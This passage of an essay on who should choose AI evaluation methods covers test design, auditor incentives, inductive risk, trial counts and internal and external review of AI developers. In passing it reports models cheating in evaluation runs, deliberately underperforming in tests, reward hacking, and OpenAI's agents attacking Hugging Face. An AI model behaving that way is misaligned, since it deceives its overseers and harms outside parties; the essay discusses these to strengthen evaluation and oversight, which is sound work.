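A cautious specialist who wanted as few releases as possible could use the same method to prevent them. Suppose only 5% of models are dangerous, so the board would release them all if there were no test. The specialist could design a test that flags every dangerous model and slightly under 47% of the safe ones. A flagged model would then have just over a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the board would hold back nearly half of all models to stop the 5% that are dangerous.

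Real designers would struggle to set a miss rate of 26%, and they seldom know what share of similar models is dangerous or what risk the board will accept. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how often defendants are guilty. Not knowing this makes a finely tuned test risky for the designer. If the board in the main example thought 35% of models were dangerous, a pass on the same test would leave a 12% chance of danger, and the board would release nothing. An unsure designer would therefore have a reason to choose a better test and leave some margin.

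Designers can produce a test that favours them without calculating how often it misses dangerous models. A weak scaffold, for example, would rarely make a safe model look dangerous, but it would let some dangerous models pass.

The example also assumes that the board understands the test perfectly. If board members believed that the test caught every dangerous model when it missed 60% of them, they would release all the models that passed, and about 20% of those would be dangerous. Evaluators rarely know their miss rate, so a board at an AI developer could easily be in this position.

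Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer reports whatever the test finds. They point to medical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in a major journal. Their result still holds if the designer can withhold findings, as long as the decision-maker knows which test the designer chose and can verify any reported findings. An AI team that runs five versions of a test and discloses only one has more power than the designer in the model.

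### Who should control testing before approval

In the test-design example, the board could only react to the designer's test. It would do better if it could require, before testing began, a miss rate of at most 5%. The designer would then have to provide a much better test or get no releases. But tests take time and money, and a demanding standard may lead a company to abandon a good product.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this problem with drug approval in mind. A company pays for research that gradually produces public evidence for or against its product, and it can give up if the evidence looks poor. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator, such as a regulator, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The paper compares three arrangements.

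| Who controls the standard | How it works | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It makes a single request, as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the evaluator to accept | Most | Fewest |
| The evaluator, during testing | The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence | Fewest | Most |
| The evaluator, in advance | The evaluator commits to a standard before research starts | In between | In between |

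An evaluator who can keep asking for more research will ask for a lot, because the company pays for it. The company expects this and gives up sooner. An evaluator who commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard encourages the company to continue, and both are at least as well off as they would be without the commitment.

Whether the company or the evaluator should control the standard depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay does no harm, a standard set in advance leads to the right decision every time, while company control leads to too many bad approvals. As research becomes more expensive or delay more harmful, company control eventually gives the greater total benefit. This is because the evaluator doesn't pay for the research or share the company's gain from approval, so it demands too much evidence and good products are lost.

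In the early twentieth century, American drug companies largely decided when to sell a drug. After a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that led to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gaining the power to require more evidence. After thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress strengthened the FDA further with amendments in 1962. Henry and Ottaviani describe the modern agency as committing to an approval standard before research starts.

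The argument for company control is weaker for dangerous AI systems. The total benefit in the theoretical model counts only the company and the evaluator, so it gives the right answer only if the evaluator's losses include the harm to everyone else. A regulator might count all of that harm, but a company's board might not. One or two weeks of automated tests is also short compared with a clinical trial, although laboratory studies take longer and commercial pressure can make even short delays expensive.

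Approval is also final in the model. In practice, a developer can withdraw an AI system that runs on its own servers, which makes an early mistake less serious, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

A larger difference is that the company in this model controls only how long testing continues. AI developers also choose the tasks, elicitation and scoring rule, so more testing may not produce better evidence. Henry and Ottaviani's evaluator commits to how convincing the evidence must be and leaves the tests open. A developer could do something similar by requiring evidence that a test catches, say, 95% of models deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability, while letting specialists update the tasks. Fixing the list of tests instead would not work for long, since Anthropic found that its specified tests went out of date within about a year.

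### An experiment with pollution auditors

The models suggest that people with an interest in the result can distort a test without lying about it, but in practice they may also lie. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing auditors' incentives would make their reports more accurate.

The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution, and send their findings to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to have degrees in relevant subjects, such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for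 the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports.

The system still worked badly. Plants could buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, so auditors had probably not taken some of the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half the plants (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study) under new rules with four parts:

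- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

The researchers also had the agency check readings at some plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just under the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

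Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules during the experiment. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so it did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Auditors with the same training reported more accurately when someone other than the company they audited assigned and paid them and might check their work. Under the old system, their qualifications had not been enough to keep a conflict of interest from distorting their reports.

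The plants also polluted less under the new rules. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. These plants had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks contributed. Comparisons outside the randomised design suggest that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. An AI developer that copied only one part, such as paying evaluators from a separate budget, could not expect the full effect. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

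The experiment is most relevant to outside assessors whom a developer chooses and pays, but employees who evaluate their own company's models face similar pressure. A developer could assign evaluators who do not report to the product team, and have a second group repeat a random sample of their tests without warning. Repeating these tests is in some ways easier than checking pollution, because the second group can test the same version of a model, while a plant's emissions may change between visits.

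Gujarat's auditors, however, were measuring known pollutants against legal limits, so a second reading could show that the first was wrong. If an AI team chooses an easy proxy task or a weak scaffold, a second group that follows the same instructions will get the same misleading score. Rewarding evaluators for matching that score would discourage them from finding a better way to draw out the model's ability. Repeat tests can therefore catch false reporting, but they can catch a bad choice of test only if the second group is free to change the method.

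## Dividing the decisions between managers and specialists

Better incentives can make evaluators more honest, but a developer still has to decide who chooses the method. It could leave the choice entirely to specialists or to managers, or divide it between them.

### The case for each arrangement

A low score is reassuring only if certain assumptions hold, and checking them takes specialist knowledge. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three for existing models: evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the proxy task also can't do the dangerous task it stands in for, and evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. To defend the second assumption in a weapons test, evaluators would need to understand the routes to a weapon as well as an attacker does, and few managers could judge whether the evaluators do. Specialists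 who choose the tests can also improve them without first explaining the change to someone who may not be able to assess it.

Specialist knowledge doesn't settle every decision. For AI systems that act on their own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the second assumption, because the system might find a route that no human would take. They think regulators could require development to stop when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Another specialist might share their doubts and still want to continue. That disagreement would be about how much risk is tolerable, and training in measurement gives neither side special authority on that question.

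Managers can claim to see the whole range of risks and trade-offs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also chose to move safety and alignment research into more secure environments first. A specialist in biology tests could estimate what two more weeks of testing would reveal, but would be less able to judge whether the same staff and computing power would prevent more harm if used for security.

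Deciding when a delay is worth it is part of the same judgement. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow down releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Managers are also answerable for the result. If specialists chose everything, an executive could blame a bad release on the test, and the specialists could reply that they had only measured the model.

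Being accountable for a decision doesn't make someone good at it, however, and managers who are accountable for a launch date have a reason to prefer lenient tests. For these reasons, the choice could be divided. Managers would decide which harms matter most, how much risk to accept and how much to spend. Specialists would decide which tasks, elicitation methods and statistics to use to answer the managers' questions. This division is difficult because many technical choices also affect how much risk the company accepts.

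### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid judgements about harm. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians often accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an effect, but that convention can't be right for both cases.

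Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it arises throughout a study, not only at the end. Toxicologists who demand stronger statistical evidence before calling a chemical harmful will raise fewer false alarms, which cost industry money, but they will miss more chemicals that damage people's health. A larger study could reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

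Scientists also take such risks when they classify their data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of the female rats' livers, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the paper industry's request, and the tumour counts differed each time. In the last review, in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree how to classify some growths and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who called every borderline growth harmless would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review.

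Reviewers who decide whether a model cheated in a borderline run are in much the same position as the pathologists. They need technical skill to understand the run, but that may not be enough to settle how to classify it. They then have to consider whether it would be worse to flag cheating wrongly or to miss it.

Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand but cannot count as evidence, so evaluators may not report whatever would lead to the decision they want. An evaluator who fears a pathogen may reasonably want stronger proof that a model is safe, but that fear is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

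### Reporting probabilities instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, as Rudner claimed, then accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. In his view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who use the result should weigh the consequences.

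This would let an AI developer divide the work neatly. Suppose specialists report an 8% chance that a model is dangerous. A board that accepts up to 10% would go ahead, and one that accepts only 1% would refuse. The specialists wouldn't need to know which board they were advising. They could also give the same figure to an executive deciding whether staff may use the model and to one deciding whether to publish its weights, although a mistake would usually do far more harm if the weights were published.

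Rudner had already considered this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports 8% has accepted the hypothesis that 8% is the right probability, and so has still judged some evidence strong enough. The reply is not very convincing on its own, because people can think something is 8% likely without first accepting a separate hypothesis about the figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

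Douglas has a better answer for AI evaluation. By the time specialists calculate a probability, they have already chosen a method, discarded some data and classified the borderline cases. People who receive only the probability cannot weigh the risks in those choices. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, another study of dioxin research, draws a similar conclusion about regulation, that risk assessors cannot claim to leave all value judgments to risk managers.

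Specialists could give a separate figure for each option, as METR did for its three ways of scoring cheating runs. That works well for one or two choices, but ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 figures, and someone would have to decide which of them the board should see. Some writers still defend value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in reply to one of them, in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

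A developer therefore can't leave every factual question to specialists and every value judgment to managers. It can, however, ask managers to say before testing how bad each kind of mistake would be. Specialists can then use that answer in their smaller choices, and tell managers about any choice that would change the verdict. For example, if managers have said that missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, reviewers should treat a doubtful run as a sign of danger.

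OpenAI has a rule of this kind for monitoring its models during training and testing. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff use their technical knowledge to judge each alert, but the company has already decided that it would rather pause unnecessarily than let a real breach continue.

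### 299 trials without a failure

Suppose managers require 95% confidence that a safeguard fails in under 1% of trials. Each trial is an attempt to get the model to help with a forbidden task, and the safeguard fails if the model helps. Both percentages are judgements about acceptable risk, so managers have a good claim to set them.

The specialists then work out how many trials they need. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. They want this to be at most 5%, so that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1% or more would seldom pass:

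0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Fifty trials without a failure, matching the number of female rats in each group of the dioxin study, would rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%.

Before managers settle on a maximum failure rate of 1%, specialists should explain what it allows. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time would meet that limit but still fail about 5,000 times in a million attempts. An attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Managers who had thought of 1% as very small might then choose a lower limit.

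Specialists should also explain the consequences of false alarms. A good safeguard can fail once by bad luck. The team could allow for one such failure by running more trials, and still limit to 5% the chance of passing a safeguard that has a 1% failure rate.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
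| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |

With the shortest test, the developer has about a 25% chance of rejecting a safeguard that is ten times better than the limit. The longest test reduces that chance to about 3% but needs more than twice as many trials. All three tests are sound, so a manager can choose among them by weighing the expense of trials against the consequences of rejecting a good safeguard.

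The specialists' harder task is to judge whether the trials are independent. Suppose the team writes 30 prompts and runs each one ten times, and the safeguard blocks every run. If the safeguard either always blocks a given prompt or never does, the team has 30 independent observations instead of 300, and can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. Because every run succeeded, the team can't tell from its own results how strongly outcomes are correlated across runs of the same prompt.

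The trials also need to be representative of real attacks, since 299 crude requests from staff are poor evidence of how the safeguard would withstand a skilled attacker. When the test allows no failures, a single doubtful run can decide the result, such as a vague answer that would help an attacker slightly. A virologist can judge how much the answer would help, but the company has to decide how much help counts as a failure. Managers and specialists should agree on that rule before anyone sees the answers.

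### What two published thresholds leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI each define a level at which AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, and meeting either of two tests is enough to reach it. The first test is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or, in OpenAI's definition, work as a superhuman research scientist. The second test is the speed of progress, and the table compares the two companies' versions of it.

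| Part of the threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities | A generation of improvement in one fifth of the time |
| Baseline | Both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Duration | Not stated for the doubling | "Sustainably for several months" |
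| Cause | It is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling | The model causes the improvement |
| Planned response | More security, monitoring and alignment work, and Risk Reports with outside review | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

A developer whose rate of progress had tripled because of automation would meet Anthropic's speed test but not OpenAI's. Better measurement would not remove that difference, because the two companies have chosen different speeds of progress at which to respond. They have also chosen different standards of evidence. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation caused the speedup, which is much easier than showing that it did. By choosing that standard, Anthropic has settled part of the inductive risk in advance, making a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely.

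Anthropic defines "double" in a footnote. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, measured as a combined gain in computing power and efficiency, then doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, as much as two normal years would bring. This settles a technical choice that could have changed the verdict, since a specialist might otherwise have taken "double" to mean an 18-fold improvement, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate on Anthropic's definition.

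Specialists still have to choose a measure of overall capability. Suppose they would expect their chosen index to rise by 10 points a year without AI's help, and it once rose by 14 points a year over three generations. Progress would have to reach 28 points a year, twice the faster rate. If the index included many tests on which models already scored close to 100%, it might never rise that fast, however quickly the models improved. Specialists also have to estimate how fast progress would be without AI, which becomes harder as researchers use AI for more of their work.

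OpenAI gives the move from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster time. This implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. OpenAI doesn't specify what counts as a generation for later models, or when one begins and ends. A two-week pause like the one in August 2026 could turn a four-week generation into a six-week one. The company would then fall short of the threshold, although its models' ability to speed up research had not changed. Specialists could exclude deliberate pauses from the count. Since that rule could decide whether OpenAI has to halt development, its leadership should approve it before anyone knows the figures.

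### Fixing the method before testing

The three test plans for the safeguard work only if the team chooses one and keeps to it. Suppose the team runs 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials, where one failure is acceptable. If it sees a second failure, it extends the test to 628. Each step matches a row of the table, but a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would now pass about 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians can design a test with several stages that keeps the figure at 5%, as long as they do so before testing starts.

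Evidence from medicine suggests that this freedom matters. Researchers now register many clinical trials in advance, stating which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease from before and after registration became standard. A much smaller share of the later trials found a benefit. One likely reason is that researchers could no longer look through several outcomes and emphasise the one that had improved. The comparison can't prove this, because other things also changed between the two periods, such as patients' ordinary care.

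A method can also turn out to be wrong after testing starts, so a developer needs a way to change it. The developer can decide in advance how to respond to foreseeable problems. For example, OpenAI has considered what to do if a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Testers would either find a way to overcome this or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A developer could similarly decide how to score cheating, and how much cheating would make a reassuring result unusable.

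When an unforeseen problem calls for a change to the method, the person who approves the change should ideally not know how it would affect the verdict. This is not always possible. The pathologists who examined the rat livers could recognise the animals on higher doses, because their slides also showed other liver damage. Reviewers of an AI evaluation may also recognise a model from the way it writes. The team should therefore report the result under the old method as well, so that executives can see how the change affected the verdict.

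A developer could treat changes to an evaluation differently depending on whether they are likely to make the model look more or less dangerous. If someone finds a better scaffold halfway through testing, the team should use it at once, because it may reveal an ability they would otherwise miss. If someone proposes to drop tasks on which the model looked dangerous, the team should test the new version of the evaluation on fresh trials before relying on it. This rule will produce more false alarms, so it makes sense only if managers have decided that missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm.

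Changes to thresholds raise the same problem over a longer period. Anthropic publishes dated notes on its policy changes. In May 2025, for example, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards covers. A public note lets outsiders see that the company has narrowed a requirement, but they still have to judge whether the reason was good. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 policy from the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's changes to excuse weakening their own commitments. A developer faces a similar problem with its test plans. If it forbids every change, staff may quietly ignore the plan, but if it allows changes too easily, the plan offers little protection.

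### Decision rights at a hypothetical developer

The table shows how a hypothetical developer might divide the decisions. The head of evaluation is a measurement specialist who does not report to anyone responsible for a product. The risk officer is a manager whose pay does not depend on release dates. "May stop it" means that someone can suspend a decision until a more senior person or the board has considered it, but cannot use this right to impose a different method.

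| Decision | Proposes | Ratifies | Challenges | May stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which harms to test for | Subject specialists | Chief executive | Outside subject experts | Board |
| 2. The capability threshold and the response to crossing it | Risk officer | Board | Head of evaluation | Nobody inside the company |
| 3. How confident the company must be that a model is below the threshold | Risk officer | Chief executive | Head of evaluation | Board |
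| 4. Tasks, comparison group and scoring rule | Evaluation team | Head of evaluation | Second evaluation team | Risk officer |
| 5. Elicitation effort and testing time | Evaluation team | Risk officer | Product manager | Head of evaluation |
| 6. Changes to the method after testing starts | Evaluation team | Head of evaluation | A specialist who has not seen the results | Risk officer |
| 7. Whether the model has crossed the threshold | Evaluation team | Head of evaluation | Second evaluation team | Risk officer, if the verdict is reassuring |
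| 8. Release and safeguards | Product manager | Chief executive | Risk officer | Board |

In the safeguard example, the chief executive would ratify the 95% and the 1% under the third decision. Under the fourth, the head of evaluation would ratify the choice of prompts and the definition of a failure. Under the fifth, the risk officer would decide whether to pay for 299 trials or 628. If the risk officer allowed time for only 50 trials, the head of evaluation could stop the test from going ahead with so few.

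Someone who wanted specialists to choose the evaluation methods would object most to the fifth decision, because a manager who controls testing time can weaken any test without changing its design. They would also want subject specialists to approve the list of harms, and might want the head of evaluation to be able to stop a release.

Someone who wanted managers to make the choice would object to the seventh decision. They could argue that the chief executive answers for the release and so should also decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. They might also say that the head of evaluation could delay any product by using the right to stop a short test.

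People who favour a split could still disagree about the fourth decision, the choice of scoring rule. The table lists it as a technical matter, but a scoring rule can decide the verdict, as it could have for GPT-5.6 Sol. One solution would be for the head of evaluation to approve ordinary scoring rules and send a rule to the risk officer whenever the plausible options could lead to different verdicts. But the head of evaluation would have to identify those rules before testing, and METR's staff may not have known how much the cheating rule would matter until they saw how often the model cheated.

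## Having the choice challenged inside and outside the company

Every decision about evaluation methods at the hypothetical developer is open to challenge. A challenge helps only if the person making it can recognise a poor method, has a reason to point it out, and can persuade or compel someone to change it. Employees may know a test well but hesitate to criticise the colleagues who built it. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but the developer controls which models and records they can examine and which staff they can talk to.

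### Effective challenge at banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. In this guidance, known as SR 11-7, they asked banks to expose their models to effective challenge, which is critical review by informed and objective people who can bring about changes. It depends on three conditions:

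- competence, because reviewers need the technical skill to analyse the model;
- incentives, which are stronger when reviewers are separate from the model's builders and their pay doesn't discourage criticism;
- influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the company and the support of senior management.

The supervisors also wanted banks to separate building a model from validating it, or checking that it works as intended. In general, validators should not be the model's builders or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Builders could do some of the checking, as long as someone independent critically reviewed it.

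An AI developer can test its own arrangements against the same three conditions of competence, incentives and influence, whatever supervisors now require of banks. Suppose a developer had to choose how to score the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A second evaluation team would have the competence to question the scoring rule, but perhaps not the influence to change it a week before release. A product manager would have more influence, but also a reason to accept whichever rule allowed the release. A risk officer might have the right incentives and enough influence, but might not realise that the rule mattered. No single person has to meet all three conditions, because the second team could find the problem and take it to the risk officer, who could suspend the decision.

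Incentives are a weak point at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to renew the one-year terms of Safety Advisory Group members, so a member who often objects could lose their place. Anthropic's internal reviewers have some protection because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive their feedback along with the Risk Report, so an executive who ignored a serious objection would know others could read it. But the reviewers still work for the company they are criticising. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals that October exposed the risks of self-policing.

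A bank's validators can also gain influence by being right, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. An AI evaluator who warns that a test would miss a dangerous model may never be proved right, so their influence has to come mainly from authority the company grants in advance.

### What an internal audit function would check

An internal audit function is a team that checks whether a company's risk management works, and reports to the board instead of senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains its place in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies have adopted. Product teams are the first line and are mainly responsible for managing risk. Risk specialists, the second line, support and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, take no direct part in the company's core work.

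An AI developer's evaluation team resembles the second line, since its results can hold back the teams that build and sell models. But someone also has to challenge the evaluation team. Product managers and executives are often poorly placed to do this, but internal auditors could.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which auditors could work.

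| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour | Quickly | Scarce AI safety specialists |
| System | Whether access controls, logs and incident response work in practice | At a moderate rate | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditors |
| Governance | Who holds decision rights, how release decisions work, and who can override them | Slowly | Auditors using established methods |

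In a governance audit, auditors who know no virology could establish whether the head of evaluation approved a scoring rule before anyone saw the results, and whether the board learned of the test's known weaknesses. In the earlier safeguard example, they could confirm that the team ran all 299 trials, but not that the prompts resembled a skilled attack. A developer that paid only for this kind of audit, which is the cheapest, could therefore get a clean report on a badly chosen test.

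Auditing the tests themselves is harder. Gomez and colleagues suggest having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. The company could give its own auditors the most sensitive information and give the specialists only what they need. This would ease the skills shortage, but the chief audit executive would still have to know which specialists to hire and what to ask them.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices.

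Friction is a particular problem when models change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between annual audits. Auditing the tests before every release would keep pace with them but could force teams to repeat evaluations and delay the product. Governance arrangements change more slowly, so a developer could audit them once a year and reserve more frequent checks for tests that affect an imminent release.

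Having auditors report to the board is meant to prevent capture, but it may not be enough. A chief executive could still influence the auditors' budget or which subjects they examine. Gomez and colleagues also note that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If board members rely on the founder to explain the technology, they may not recognise a serious finding when auditors report it.

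The evidence that internal audit works comes mostly from other settings. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these associations don't prove that the auditors caused the improvement. Financial auditors can also compare a company's accounts with a recognised accounting standard, whereas someone auditing a new test of AI research ability has no equally settled standard.

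Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets developers decide who carries out the assessment. A developer could use an internal audit team, but could also comply without one.

### Shared blind spots

Even competent, independent-minded employees may share the assumptions of the team they are checking. Suppose an evaluation has 100 flaws, and each of two teams working alone would find 70 of them. If their chances of finding each flaw are independent, the two teams together will miss about nine.

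Now suppose that 20 of the flaws come from an assumption that everyone at the company shares, such as that attackers will use only one model at a time. Neither team can find those 20. If each team still finds 70 flaws, it finds 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. Together the teams will miss about one of those 80, plus all 20 that come from the shared assumption. A third internal team could add only about one more flaw, while an outsider who doubted the assumption could find many of the remaining ones.

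### External review at Anthropic

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve its choice of reviewers.

The power to request a review is useful if executives are satisfied with a method that deserves more scrutiny. The power to approve reviewers makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one. But Anthropic still selects the reviewer, so the Trust can reject an unsuitable candidate but not appoint a better one. An experiment in Gujarat separated pollution auditors more strongly from the plants they audited, because researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.

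The Trust also has to know when to request a review. Its regular briefings come from Anthropic, so if staff overlook a weakness in a test or leave it out of a briefing, the Trust may see no reason to ask for a review. It could address this by requesting reviews on a regular schedule or of randomly chosen reports.

Anthropic's rules on reviewers' expertise help ensure that reviewers are competent. The reviewers have less influence over the evaluation method, because they examine an assessment already based on test results. They can still recommend a better test for the next report or show that the current evidence is too weak to support the company's conclusion.

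In early 2026 Anthropic added separate channels for employees to report suspected breaches of its policy and to ask informally about possible violations. But the policy doesn't specify which tests staff must use, so an employee who is right that an evaluation is misleading might still have no breach to report.

### The September pledges

A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on its writers to include the important evidence. An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal models, data or staff, and so can look for evidence directly.

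Evaluators had been asking for this kind of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, made the case for it that May in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In black-box testing, evaluators can send a model questions and see its answers, but cannot examine how it works or how the company trained it. Apollo considered this useful for an initial assessment but argued that testing for threats such as deception required more access.

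Developers had already given outsiders some internal access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning models write out before answering). Participants also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which non-public information METR could include in its public report.

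The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents increased pressure for closer scrutiny. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

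Better access for assessors doesn't guarantee that the public learns more, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

OpenAI has also tried to influence how outside evaluators work. In May it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design valid evaluations. Ten days after Altman's pledge, it set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if the problem is a security hole that an attacker could use. But a developer that decides what assessors should test, and how, can also steer them away from questions it hasn't thought of.

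### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for each are different.

| Assessor | Question | Control over the method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine human control, and would OpenAI notice? | Apollo runs independent tests of four agreed claims | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
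| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its own checks missed? | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run | Samples of intermediate models, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | Transluce reviews the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
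| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Goodfire uses its own software to analyse models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour.)

Transluce's assignment bears most directly on the choice of evaluation methods. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Transluce plans to share its views with both the company and the public, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its criticism could therefore improve the tests for later models.

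But its review covers alignment evaluations, and none of the four assignments covers OpenAI's tests for biological or hacking abilities. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An outsider could therefore complete any of these assessments without asking who set the indicative thresholds for dangerous capabilities or whether they are too high.

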